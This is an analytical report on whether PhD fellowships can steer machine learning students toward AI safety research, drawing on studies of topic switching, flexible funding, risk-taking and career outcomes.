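Most researchers avoid the difficulty of switching topics by moving slowly. Lab Manager's *Advancing the Science of Science* describes a study in which few scientists left their original focus. Those who did moved gradually, and their new interests tended to include favourite topics from earlier in their careers. A fellowship that starts with a modest change of topic therefore fits how scientists already behave, though the funder may wait years to see a large change.

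### Whether students are easier to move

The scientists in Myers's data had a lot to lose by changing topics. On average they had won their first major NIH grant about eight years earlier, and a single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. A first-year machine learning student has perhaps one or two papers, and a student who switches from image generation to interpretability can keep the same software and hardware, which work well enough for the new topic.

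Many students change subject at the start of a PhD without any special payment. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,347 PhD applications made to a large American public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the doctoral programme. Some of these moves were tiny, such as from biology to cell biology, but the figure still suggests much more movement than among established scientists.

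The researchers measured the distance between two subjects, on a scale from 0 to 1, by comparing the words used in their published abstracts. The average move was 0.305, roughly the distance from physics to astronomy. A move of that size was associated with a 0.80-percentage-point lower chance of admission (95 percent interval about 0.2 to 1.4 points), after controlling for grades, test scores, previous university and other recorded differences between applicants. The base admission rate was 15.0 percent. A drop of 0.06 in undergraduate grade point average, on a four-point scale, has about the same effect.

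A machine learning student might face a small part of that penalty. Xiang and colleagues put computer hardware and theoretical computer science 0.07 apart. If the penalty grew linearly with distance, it would be about 0.2 points for a move of that length. But it may not grow that way. Before adjusting for grades, people who made smaller moves did 1.4 points worse than other applicants to the same programme, while people who made larger moves did 1.2 points worse. Admissions committees may care more about whether applicants change subject than about how far they move.

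In the main analysis, the penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a reference from someone in the new field, but the difference was not statistically significant. It was significant with the other two measures of distance that the researchers tried. If the pattern is real, a few months with a mentor in AI safety might help a student enter a PhD group in the field, partly because the mentor can write a reference.

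Changing topic may set a student back more after admission. At any given point in the PhD, the average student who had changed subject was 10.7 percent less likely to graduate than a comparable student who had not, with an interval from about 1 to 19 percent. Those who changed published about as much and were cited about as often. A fellow who changes subject in the second year of a three-year fellowship could easily run out of money before the new research produces a thesis. Xiang and colleagues warn that changing subject may not be the cause of the slower graduation, since people who like novelty may be more likely both to change subject and to leave.

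The evidence above concerns students who had already decided to move. The United States has also tried paying undergraduates to choose particular subjects. From 2006 to 2011, the National SMART Grant gave low-income students up to $4,000 a year in their third and fourth years if they majored in science, engineering, mathematics or certain foreign languages and kept their grades up. Students qualified only if their family's resources fell below a cutoff, so economists could use a regression discontinuity, which compares students just below the cutoff with those just above it.

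Denning and Turley (2017), in *Was That SMART?*, found that eligible students at public universities in Texas were about 3 percentage points more likely to major in one of the subjects. Evans (2017), in *SMART Money*, found no detectable effect in Ohio. Most of the money therefore probably went to students who would have chosen these subjects anyway. A PhD fellowship may have a larger effect on machine learning students, because it is worth far more than $4,000 a year and switching between two machine learning topics is a much smaller change than switching from history to physics. The grant also arrived after many students had missed the introductory courses that a science degree requires.

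Machine learning went through a large change of topic after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Over the following years, deep learning displaced many older statistical methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, in the decade before the change. For each year up to 2022, they measured persistence as the similarity, on a scale from 0 to 100, between a researcher's new papers at these conferences and their earlier ones.

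Persistent researchers published more, but their papers ranked lower for citations. In a model that accounts for past performance and collaborators, 10 more points of persistence were associated with about 0.3 more papers a year after the change, and with a drop of about 2 percentile points in citation rank among papers at the same conference that year. Before the change, persistence made no detectable difference to citations. Researchers who had been successful, or who worked in established teams, adapted more slowly.

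This seems to conflict with the pivot penalty, possibly because the two studies cover different kinds of moves. Hill and colleagues averaged over moves in every direction, including into areas with no ready audience. The machine learning researchers who changed most were often moving in the same direction as their field, and found a growing audience. Their output still suffered. The comparison also leaves out anyone whose new work the conferences rejected that year, so it may miss the least successful moves.

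The deep learning case suggests that the cost of changing a student's topic depends on where the student expects the field to go. A student who expects interpretability to become widespread soon may take it up without a fellowship, but may want a lot of money to enter a subject that looks likely to stay small. Students in 2012 also had few papers on the older methods, so they had less to lose by switching, though Bao and colleagues did not study them separately. The researchers in that study had been publishing for more than a decade, on average, when deep learning took off.

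### How far safety topics are from ordinary machine learning

Safety research covers several kinds of work, some probably closer to mainstream machine learning than others. No published study appears to have measured these distances, so the table is an inference from the skills, tools and outlets that each kind of work needs. The starting point is a student who trains neural networks and runs experiments on them.

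| Topic | What the student can reuse | What the student must learn or give up | Likely distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (making models reliable on unusual or hostile inputs) | Training methods, benchmarks, conferences and often the supervisor | Judgement about which failures could cause serious harm | Short |
| Interpretability | Programming skills, open models, conferences | Methods for analysing a model's internal activity; less agreement on what counts as progress | Short to moderate |
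| Dangerous-capability testing | Experience of running models and designing experiments | Knowledge of a subject such as biology or computer security; some results the student can't publish | Moderate |
| Theoretical alignment (for example, what it would mean for a system to accept correction) | Some mathematics | Logic, decision theory or unfamiliar mathematics; fewer experiments, supervisors and outlets | Long |

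A student's background can reverse this order. A student who proves theorems about learning algorithms may find theoretical alignment closer than interpretability, and a philosophy graduate may find it even closer. Distance also depends on the department. If nobody there can supervise interpretability, even a student with all the right skills may have to change universities to work on it.

Robustness is probably the cheapest topic to fund, but it may also be the one where a fellowship changes students' research least. Thousands of machine learning papers already deal with models that fail on unusual inputs. A student who works on errors caused by bad lighting could describe the same project as safety research and receive the award without changing topic, and the funder would still count them as a safety fellow. Narrower conditions, such as requiring work on failures in systems that act without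 supervision, would help but would also cost more.

Few students would drift into theoretical alignment, so a student who moved there because of an award would be a clear case of steering. But a larger stipend can't supply a supervisor, a journal, or a job after graduation. Students may reasonably refuse even a generous offer if they expect to be unemployable afterwards. Those who accept will tend to be people who were already reading about the subject, so the money would again go to students who were already heading there.

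If funding steers students at all, it probably works best for topics moderately far from their current work, where they can reuse most of their skills but would not have switched without the money. Interpretability and some capability testing may be such topics for many experimental students. That may change as these topics become more popular, because students will then choose them without being paid to switch.

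None of the estimates gives a dollar price for changing topic. Applying Myers's fourfold increase to the $34,000 median stipend for a computer science fellow would give $136,000 a year. That is almost certainly too high for a student moving from robustness to interpretability, because a research grant pays for a laboratory as well as its leader, and the leader has an established line of work to give up. The Texas result, where a few thousand dollars changed the choices of a few students in a hundred, may be closer for someone near the start of a PhD, but it concerns undergraduates choosing a degree. The price could be anywhere between the two, and it could be almost nothing for students who only needed a supervisor's permission.

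Safety funders could narrow this range using records they already hold. Applicants submit earlier papers and a proposal, and a text comparison like Myers's would show how much each proposal differs from the applicant's earlier work. If a funder raised its stipend between two rounds, it could check whether the new applicants proposed larger changes of topic or whether the same kind of people applied in larger numbers.

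## Whether flexible funding makes researchers take more risks

Changing topic sets a student back by some amount of time on average, but the result is also uncertain. A student who could easily manage a three-month delay may not be able to go two years without a paper, and may turn down a project because of that risk even if it is worth trying on average.

Most economists of science call research risky when its possible results vary widely, with a greater chance of both great success and failure. Suppose one project is certain to produce a paper with 20 citations, while another has a 10 percent chance of producing a paper with 200 citations and otherwise produces nothing. Both average 20 citations, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 60 for the second. A student who needs a paper to graduate should choose the first. A funder that mainly wants major results would rather have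 100 students each try a project like the second. About ten would succeed, and if the projects are independent, the chance that all of them fail is less than 1 in 30,000.

Risk is different from novelty. A student who runs a standard method on a new kind of data may do something novel at little risk. Trying to prove a famous conjecture is very risky, even though the question is old. Researchers often measure novelty instead of risk because failed projects leave little record. Still, the two tend to go together. According to Wang, Veugelers and Stephan in *Bias against novelty in science*, novel research has a higher chance of major impact and a higher risk of failure, and its impact may take longer to appear. The delay is a problem for students, who need a job soon after they finish.

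### Three ways that funding could encourage risk

Long funding gives a researcher time to try again. If a risky project takes a year and has a 30 percent chance of working, a student with three years of funding can make three attempts, which raises the chance of at least one success to 66 percent.

A strict review after the first year would undo this, because 70 percent of the students would have no results to show. A fellowship's tolerance of early failure therefore matters as well as its length. Pierre Azoulay, an economist at MIT, told MIT News that "the researcher has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished." Students must also be free to change plans, because they can make three attempts only if the funder lets them drop a project that isn't working.

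But secure money also lets people lose focus. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, emphasize the value of paying in stages, which lets a funder stop supporting work that isn't making progress. A funder can pay in stages and still tolerate failure if reviewers ask what the student tried and learned. Counting papers instead gives the student a reason to choose a low-risk project from the start.

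### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence that flexible funding works comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports biomedical scientists. HHMI chooses people rather than projects. In the 1990s it appointed its investigators for five years, usually renewed them at least once, and let them move money to a new approach when the first one failed. An ordinary grant from the National Institutes of Health was shorter, paid for a specified project, and was hard to renew after poor results.

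In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose records resembled the investigators', then compared how each group's work changed after the HHMI appointments.

HHMI appointments raised the number of papers by 39 percent, and the number in the top 1 percent for citations by 96 percent. Investigators also produced 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the scientist's least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' ages. They used more novel keywords than the prizewinners, and their keywords changed more after the appointment, which suggests they moved into new subjects.

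The flops matter because HHMI might have picked scientists who were about to do their best work, in which case their hits should have increased and their flops become rarer. But flops grew roughly in line with the total number of papers, so the share of papers that flopped barely changed, while the share that became hits rose by about 40 percent. The spread of results widened, though mostly at the top. The evidence that HHMI investigators did better work is therefore stronger than the evidence that they failed more often. The change in keywords is probably the best sign that they explored more.

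An HHMI appointment brought prestige and more money for longer, with fewer conditions. Any of these could explain part of the result. Prestige alone can attract good students and collaborators, as well as readers who cite the work. A PhD fellowship offers a much smaller version of the same package, and nobody knows which parts a funder must keep to get a similar result.

The investigators were also established scientists with laboratories. If a project failed, they could usually return to ordinary grants and a university post, while a PhD student might leave without the degree.

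### When selection works against risk

A funder can offer good conditions for risky research but choose researchers who are unlikely to do it. The European Research Council (ERC) began in 2007 with a mission to support "high-risk/high-gain" research. Its grants last five years and averaged about €2 million in the early rounds, and its governing council told reviewers not to avoid risk.

Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2025), in *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research*, studied applicants from 2007 to 2013. An earlier version, *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research* (2022), gives the full method. The researchers looked for papers that cited a pair of journals no earlier paper had cited together, and scored each new pair by

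novelty = 1 − (cosine similarity between the two journals' citation patterns over the previous three years)

A new pairing of a physics journal with a law journal would therefore score higher than a pairing of two physics journals. The researchers called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1 percent for its field and year. About 14 percent of applicants had written at least one such paper in the five years before they applied.

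These applicants were less likely to win a grant than others with similar publication and citation records. The estimate in the earlier version implies that a 10 percent chance would fall to about 7 percent. Having highly cited papers helped, but applicants who also had highly novel papers still did worse than those who did not. Raw success rates were similar for applicants with and without highly novel papers, apparently because those with novel papers were also more likely to have written highly cited ones.

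Veugelers and colleagues report a larger penalty for novelty among early-career applicants. The estimate for that group alone is convincing, but the difference between early-career and established applicants is well within the margin of error. The researchers also couldn't read the proposals, so the panels may have objected to something other than novelty.

The same study tested whether the money changed what winners did and found no detectable effect among established scientists. Early-career winners became more likely to publish highly novel work than finalists who lost, but about three fifths of that gap arose because the losers' highly novel work declined. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the losers had learned that panels do not reward novelty. They had a reason to adapt, since about 37 percent of unsuccessful applicants for the ERC's starting grants apply again. A competition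 for bold research could therefore lead some applicants to take fewer risks, and comparing winners with losers would make this look like a benefit of the award.

The early-career effect also depends on the measure and the field. It disappeared when the researchers widened the definition to the top 5 percent of papers, and when they measured unusual rather than entirely new journal pairs. It appeared in the physical sciences and engineering but not in the life sciences. In a 2025 conference paper, *How Groundbreaking is ERC-Funded Science?*, Ciarli, Visentin and Yildiz found that ERC funding did not raise the novelty of researchers' work relative to that of equally excellent applicants who missed out.

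Panels elsewhere seem to behave similarly. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School that Veugelers and colleagues describe, reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals. At a Swiss programme for breakthrough research, scientists with a record of novel work were more likely to apply but less likely to win. Removing the panel may not help, because when the US National Science Foundation let its own staff fund risky projects without outside review, they used only a small part of the money available.

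However, panels do have some skill. Proposals that NIH reviewers rated higher produced more hit papers. Some of the novel proposals that panels reject are probably bad, and a funder that favoured novelty for its own sake would pay for more bad proposals.

### Junior researchers in Japan

Japanese universities have traditionally given professors some research money, known as block funding, without a competition, and professors can also apply for competitive grants. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding model and creativity in science*, asked scientists how they had paid for the work behind a particular paper, and analysed 1,399 projects. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least a quarter of its money came from outside the institution, and measured a paper's novelty by how rarely other papers cited the same pairs of journals.

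Competitively funded papers were more novel overall than block-funded ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected, but the result depended on rank. Among associate and full professors, competitively funded papers were about 0.29 standard deviations more novel, while among assistant professors they were about 0.16 standard deviations less novel.

The penalty for junior researchers could arise because panels reject their unusual ideas, or because winning a grant makes them cautious. To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues split the projects by whether they had gone as planned. If a project followed its plan, the grant probably hadn't changed its course, so any difference in novelty would mostly reflect selection. The penalty appeared in these projects and was larger in those that had changed course, which suggests that both explanations are partly right. Junior researchers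 may feel bound to deliver what they promised. Wang and colleagues say that this test rests on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

Block funding in Japan went to a research unit headed by a full professor, so it did not give young researchers full freedom either. The professor may have suggested some of the novel ideas. An assistant professor on block funding was in some ways like a PhD student whose supervisor has plenty of unrestricted money.

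PhD fellowships mix competitive and block funding. A panel selects the students as it would for a competitive grant, but a flexible award supports them more or less as block funding would. Wang and colleagues liken the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowships to HHMI funding for this reason. A targeted fellowship that holds students to a detailed proposal is closer to the competitive grants that seem to have made junior researchers cautious.

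### Experiments on grant length

A real experiment with research grants would be very expensive, so Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, ran one with hypothetical grants. They asked 4,175 American professors what they would do with an unexpected grant that they could use for any research. Each professor saw a randomly chosen amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a randomly chosen length between two and ten years. The professors then picked from a list of five changes the two most important ones the grant would let them make.

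| Change | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Increase the size of ongoing projects | 61% |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% |
| Increase speed | 36% |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% |

Longer grants made tenured professors, but not untenured ones, more likely to choose riskier projects. A professor who must renew a contract every year or two has to produce results within that time, however long the grant lasts. Larger grants shifted professors of all kinds toward expanding existing projects, while smaller grants shifted them toward new directions.

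The effects were small. Making a grant 15 to 30 percent longer or larger changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The professors also cared much more about money than time. In a second exercise, Myers and Tham modelled the value of a grant as

value = amount^γ × duration^(1 − γ)

and estimated γ at about 0.8. In this model, 10 percent more money raises a grant's value by about 8 percent, and 10 percent more time raises it by about 2 percent. The average professor would give up around $50,000 for an extra year. Myers and Tham conclude that grant design matters more for who applies than for what the winners do.

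The professors were describing what they would do with hypothetical grants, and only 3.3 percent of those invited completed the survey. But the grants were randomly assigned, so the comparison between long and short grants does not depend on who usually wins them. The HHMI and ERC studies could not guarantee this.

Evidence on tenure fits the idea that job security matters. *Tenure and research trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng et al., 2025) followed more than 12,000 American academics. *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?*, a summary by Kellogg Insight (2025), reports that tenured researchers may publish less but often have more novel ideas. Age and experience change along with tenure, so job security may explain only part of this.

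### What a stipend protects a student from

No published experiment appears to have varied the length or conditions of PhD stipends and measured how much risk the students took. The closest evidence is one National Science Foundation fellow's remark that the award had allowed riskier research.

Like professors without tenure, students must soon persuade someone to employ them, so a longer award might do little to make them take more risks. But a fellowship is a student's salary, whereas a professor's grant usually pays for research on top of a salary. Five guaranteed years therefore give a student more security than five years of grant money give a professor on a one-year contract, at least until the student starts looking for a job.

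An independent stipend protects a student's income if their laboratory's grant lapses. Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, used tax records to study American laboratories that relied on a single major NIH grant. When that funding lapsed for more than 30 days, the laboratory's staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of 40 percent. About half of those who lost American jobs this way appeared to leave the country permanently.

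The table lists the main risks of a safety PhD and how a multi-year stipend changes them. All entries except the one on income risk are inferences from how PhDs work.

| Risk | With a multi-year stipend |
|---|---|
| The supervisor's grant runs out | Removed while the award lasts |
| Grant duties or teaching leave too little time | Mostly removed, though some departments require teaching |
| The funder stops paying after a bad year | Remains if renewal depends on early results |
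| The project produces nothing publishable | Remains, but the student may have time for another attempt |
| The experiments need too much computing | Remains unless the award includes a computing budget |
| Nobody hires the student afterwards | Remains |

A stipend therefore protects students best during the PhD and hardly at all at the end of it. It is most useful for a project that may need two or three attempts but little computing, and whose failures a student can write up. It helps much less with a project that could take up the whole PhD before anyone knows whether it worked. It also doesn't remove the penalty for moving to a distant topic, which comes from inexperience rather than lack of income.

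Selection is a serious problem for safety fellowships as well. About 6 percent of applications to the Cooperative AI Foundation succeeded in 2026, a lower rate than the ERC's. With so many good candidates, a panel can easily insist on earlier publications and a plan that is sure to work. Applicants who expect this will propose cautious projects, even if the funder would have let them try something bolder.

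Paying students to work on safety may produce a lot of cautious research, because not all safety topics are risky. A student who adds questions to an existing test for dangerous capabilities can be fairly sure of a result, while one who tries to show that a model has no hidden goals may finish without an answer. A targeted fellowship pays both the same, and the first student has an easier time getting it renewed.

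Safety research's risk as a career, compared with the rest of machine learning, increasingly depends on the topic. Anthropic and OpenAI now run their own safety fellowships, and AI companies hire people for interpretability and capability testing. A student in these areas could find work outside universities and use many of the same skills in other machine learning jobs. For these students, safety is probably no longer a much riskier career choice, so a stipend offered as insurance should change fewer decisions than it once did.

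Theoretical alignment remains riskier because it has fewer employers and its skills transfer less easily. Even in the more popular areas, much of the demand comes from a handful of companies. If one of them cuts its safety team, many graduates will be looking for similar jobs at the same time. A first-year student also has to guess what those companies will want in about five years, after the stipend has ended.

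## Whether fellowships change careers

Funders usually hope that a fellowship will keep affecting a recipient's career after the stipend ends. It might bring someone into a field they would not otherwise have entered, keep someone in research who would have left, or lead a researcher to work for a university or non-profit instead of a company. A fellowship can have one of these effects without the others. For example, a generous stipend might persuade a software engineer to start a PhD but have no influence on the job they take five years later.

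### Entering a field

The size of a stipend affects how many people apply for it. Freeman, Chang and Chiang (2009), in *Supporting "The Best and Brightest" in Science and Engineering*, examined applications to the National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship from 1952 to 2004. The agency raised the stipend in large, irregular steps and let inflation erode it in between, so the researchers had something close to a series of experiments. They compared each year's stipend with the average pay of college graduates aged 21 to 25, which is roughly what a student gives up by staying at university.

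When the stipend rose by 10 percent relative to graduate pay, applications rose by 8 to 10 percent the following year. A one-point rise in unemployment among college graduates also raised applications by about 10 percent, but the effect of the stipend hardly changed when the researchers allowed for this. The largest increase in the stipend began in 1999 and took it from $15,000 to $27,500 within four years. Applications grew from 4,852 in 1998 to 8,939 in 2004.

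Students with high test scores responded more strongly than the rest. A 10 percent higher stipend attracted about 12 percent more applicants who scored at least 770 out of 800 on the quantitative part of the GRE, the standard American admissions test for graduate study. The number of applicants with very high undergraduate grades rose by only 4 or 5 percent. Because the panels could choose from a stronger pool, winners' average quantitative scores rose by about 3 points and their verbal scores by 3 or 4, though their grades did not change.

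Freeman and colleagues infer that the extra applicants would have done well in other careers. A safety funder competing with technology companies wants to attract such people. A fellowship should also be more likely to change the careers of applicants who come partly for the money, since fewer of them would have done safety research without it. But these applicants may also be the first to leave when the money stops.

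A funder with a larger budget can also make more awards. Freeman and colleagues estimated that an extra $10 million in 2004 would have paid for either 333 fellows beyond the 1,020 that the agency supported or stipends about a third higher. The additional fellows would have scored only 5 points lower than the existing ones on the quantitative test, though 29 points lower on the verbal test. The programme was therefore rejecting many students who were nearly as good at mathematics as those it accepted.

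More applicants do not necessarily mean more scientists, because many of them would have gone to graduate school anyway. Freeman and colleagues also studied enrolment, using 18 years of national figures. A 10 percent higher stipend was associated with about 4 percent more Americans starting full-time graduate study in science and engineering. Roughly 50,000 started each year, so the increase is about 2,000 people. The agency awarded half that many fellowships annually, so the fellowships alone can't have paid for all of them. Other funders may have raised their own stipends in response, or some students may have applied, lost and enrolled anyway. The job market may also explain the increase, since the estimate did not account for unemployment and enrolment rose most after the technology crash of 2000. The researchers call this part of their evidence "suggestive".

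*Funding the U.S. Scientific Training Ecosystem* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers better evidence that funding brings in additional people. It draws on data covering nearly everyone who has earned an American science or engineering PhD since 1950, and on differences in government support between agencies and over time. The results suggest that each additional government-funded trainee leads to about one additional PhD. If public money had merely replaced money from universities or companies, the number of PhDs would have barely changed.

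The result is encouraging for anyone who wants more scientists, but it is weak evidence about what they study. Suppose a safety funder takes over the stipend of a machine learning student who had already planned an interpretability thesis, and the student's supervisor uses the freed grant money to admit someone to work on medical imaging. The fellowship has added one PhD, consistent with the national figures, but it hasn't added any safety research.

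Most government support also reaches students through grants to their universities, and these grants often create new places in laboratories. A fellowship for a student who already has a place creates a new one only indirectly. A safety funder could get closer to the one-for-one result by paying departments to admit students they would otherwise reject, but it would have to rely on each department to judge who was interested in safety.

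### Staying in research

It is easier to study whether fellowships keep people in research after the PhD, when many scientists leave. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for two kinds of NIH award between 1980 and 2000. Postdoctoral fellowships paid new PhDs for up to three years, while standard research grants went to established scientists and averaged $1.7 million.

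Reviewers scored each application, and the NIH mostly funded the best scores until the money ran out. This allowed a regression discontinuity analysis, although the cutoff was not strict. About a quarter of the fellowship applicants with good enough scores did not receive an award, because officials passed them over or they declined it. Another 7 percent received one despite missing the cutoff.

Jacob and Lefgren therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the design, which treats the cutoff as an instrumental variable. Scoring on the favorable side of the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of a fellowship by 34 percentage points. In a simpler estimate, they also compared all winners with all losers, adjusting for their scores, backgrounds and earlier publications.

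| Publications in the five years after applying | Postdoctoral fellowship | Research grant |
|---|---|---|
| Average for unsuccessful applicants | 4.6 | about 14 |
| Effect of the award, adjusting for scores and background | +0.67 | +1.18 |
| Effect of the award, using the cutoff | +0.86 | +0.85 |
| Researchers' summary of the relative effect | about 20% | about 7% |

The postdoctoral fellowship had a larger proportional effect, and some of it probably came from people who would otherwise have stopped doing research. Winners were 11 percent more likely to publish anything in the five years after applying, and 23 percent more likely to publish at least five papers. The journal version, *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011), reports the same 20 percent increase.

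However, publishing is only a rough sign of staying in research, because someone who takes a research job at a company that publishes little looks the same in these data as someone who leaves science. The cutoff estimates also showed no increase in the NIH funding fellows received six to ten years after applying. An increase might have been expected if many more of them had gone on to run laboratories.

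Jacob and Lefgren also tried, unusually, to measure whether the award affected what scientists studied. Each NIH institute supports research on its own group of subjects, such as cancer or the heart. The researchers scored each journal by its share of all the papers by scientists the institute had funded, then averaged these scores over each applicant's publications. Fellows scored about 9 percent higher than comparable unsuccessful applicants, so the fellows may have moved slightly toward the institute's subjects. The cutoff method gave an estimate of about 7 percent, which could have been due to chance. Either effect would be a small return on up to three years' salary for a funder that wants to change research topics, though the measure would miss any change of topic within the same journals.

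### When unsuccessful applicants find other money

The research grants had surprisingly little effect for their size. The 95 percent interval for the cutoff estimate runs from about one publication fewer to 2.8 more, compared with a typical output of 14 publications. One explanation is that extra money doesn't help established scientists much. Another is displacement, in which scientists who don't win a grant carry on with money from elsewhere.

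Jacob and Lefgren looked for displacement by reading the acknowledgements in two papers by each of 500 randomly chosen applicants. Unsuccessful applicants were less likely to thank the NIH but just as likely to name at least one funder. The average paper listed 2.45 funding sources, so a scientist who was denied a grant could often rely on a co-author's. Winning an NIH grant also reduced a scientist's funding from the National Science Foundation, but only by about $22,000 over five years.

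Jacob and Lefgren's evidence that displacement caused these findings is suggestive at best. A paper's acknowledgements don't show how much each funder gave, and scientists who found no funding may have published nothing and so dropped out of the sample. There were also signs that research-grant winners near the cutoff had been less productive than the losers before they applied, which would make the grants look less effective than they were.

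They also argue that displacement should be strongest when many funders want the same things and can all recognise a good scientist, because someone rejected by one funder will soon find another. An award is harder to replace if the funder has unusual aims or knows something about the applicant that others don't.

This suggests that, within AI safety, displacement is greater in interpretability, where a good student can approach university supervisors, philanthropies and several companies. It is probably smaller in theoretical alignment, because few other funders want the work. A funder could also reduce displacement by looking for promising students at universities where others seldom recruit.

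Displacement among individuals doesn't mean that the money achieves nothing overall, as in the earlier case of two safety funders whose awards overlap. Jacob and Lefgren point out that the NIH may increase the total amount of research even if a scientist who loses one of its grants is no worse off. If Jacob and Lefgren are right, one would expect the one-for-one result that Shvadron and colleagues found.

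### Officials who overrule the scores

Regression discontinuity depends on the rule that decides who wins, and funders may not follow that rule strictly. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, studied the same NIH postdoctoral fellowships using applications from 1996 to 2008. They interviewed officials at four institutes and learned that staff reread the applications with the best scores, argued for those that matched the institute's priorities, and sent recommendations to a director who made the final choice.

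About one application in eight received a decision that did not match its score, and the share ranged from 7 to 21 percent across funding rounds. Heggeness and colleagues conclude that regression discontinuity is not a valid way to study these awards. They add that the earlier analysis grouped applications by institute and year, although officials made separate decisions in each of the several rounds held every year.

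The warning is important, but it may not invalidate the earlier estimate. Jacob and Lefgren knew that officials sometimes departed from the scores, and their method uses only the part of an applicant's chances that depends on the score. If officials pick a few favourites from further down the list, the jump in applicants' chances at the cutoff gets smaller and the estimate becomes less precise, but not necessarily biased. A slightly misplaced cutoff would have much the same effect.

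Bias is a greater danger if officials influence where the cutoff falls. An institute might stretch its budget to fund the next applicant in line because that applicant looks especially promising. Researchers who worked out the cutoff from the awards would then place that applicant just on the winning side. Jacob and Lefgren compared fellowship winners and losers near the cutoff and found no sign that they had differed before applying.

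Heggeness and colleagues instead matched winners with losers who had similar scores, backgrounds and application dates, and recorded their outcomes at least four years later. Before matching, 26.6 percent of winners and 16.5 percent of losers later received an NIH research award. Matching reduced this gap from 10 percentage points to between 4.0 and 6.3, so roughly half of it was a selection effect. The fellowship also raised the chance of winning a major independent grant, the kind that usually supports a scientist's own laboratory, by 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points.

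Much of this probably came from persistence. Fellows were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to apply for an NIH research award at least once, and they submitted more applications on average. Writing a successful proposal early may have made the next one less daunting. This supports the idea that fellowships keep people in research, but only in research that the NIH funds, because scientists who moved to company laboratories counted as having left research.

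Heggeness and colleagues abandoned the cutoff because officials had discretion over awards. That discretion could also bias their matched comparisons, because matching can't account for whatever officials saw in the full applications. One of the stricter comparisons, which matched on scores within the same institute and year, put the effect on later awards at 1.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

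Even the higher estimates imply a considerable cost for each extra scientist. Heggeness and colleagues put the cost of a typical two-year fellowship at about $120,000. A hundred fellowships would therefore cost $12 million and produce between 2.6 and 4.6 additional holders of a major grant, which is $2.6 million to $4.6 million for each additional holder. The net cost to the public is lower, because many applicants who don't win a fellowship would have drawn a salary from another government grant.

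### Fellowships compared with assistantships

The results may be more favourable for postdocs than for PhD students because new PhDs who do not get a postdoctoral fellowship may leave research altogether. PhD students without a fellowship usually continue doing research as research assistants.

For some students, an assistantship may even be a better start to a research career than a fellowship. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari compared new biomedical PhDs by their main source of funding. According to *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, they found that research assistants were 4.6 to 11 percentage points more likely than fellows to take a job in research and development. This may be because professors benefit directly from assistants' work and so have more reason to train and supervise them closely.

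Fellows and assistants differ in other ways, and fellows may have had more attractive offers outside research. The comparison of National Science Foundation winners with honorable mentions, which controlled for more of these differences, found no clear effect on whether people's first jobs involved research. The two studies give little reason to think that replacing an assistantship with a fellowship keeps more PhD students in research. A safety fellowship might still keep a student in research if they disliked the assistantship's topic enough to consider quitting.

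Staying longer is not always a benefit, either. *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015) compared postdocs before and after the US government's 1997 decision to increase the NIH's budget sharply. Overall, postdocs after the decision spent longer in these temporary positions without publishing significantly more. The pattern was clearest among US citizens, while permanent residents from abroad published more without staying longer. A funder that measured success by how many people were still in the field after five years would have counted the longer stays as a success.

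*Early-career setback and future career impact* compares young scientists who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one, and finds that those who missed did better in the long run. They may have worked harder after the rejection or changed their plans for the better, and some of the weaker ones may have given up. A good applicant whom a funder turns down may still go on to work in the field.

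Biomedical careers also differ from computing careers. In 2024, 65 percent of new American PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences went on to a postdoc in the United States, compared with 25.1 percent in computer and information sciences, according to ITIF's *Don't Push STEM Talent Out* (2026). Most computing graduates never take the kind of job the NIH fellowships pay for. Machine learning researchers can also continue doing research outside the university, since companies run some of the largest laboratories in the field. For these graduates, the choice of employer probably matters more than whether they stay in research.

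### Choosing an employer

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a PhD fellowship changes the kind of employer a machine learning graduate chooses. The closest evidence comes from law and teaching, where graduates also choose between a well-paid job and one they may consider more useful.

New York University's law school used a lottery to assign students one of two kinds of financial aid. Some took out loans, which the school promised to help repay if they went into public interest law, such as legal aid for poor clients. The others had their tuition waived, but owed the money back if they took better-paid work. The two packages had the same monetary value, so a student who cared only about money should have made the same career choice under either.

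Field's 2009 paper *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice* reports that students with waivers were 36 to 45 percent more likely than those with loans to take a first job in public interest law. If 20 in 100 students with loans had chosen such jobs, that would mean 27 to 29 in 100 with waivers. When students learned the result of the lottery before enrolling, those offered the waiver were also twice as likely to enrol. Field attributes these differences to people's dislike of being in debt, even when somebody else has promised to pay it off.

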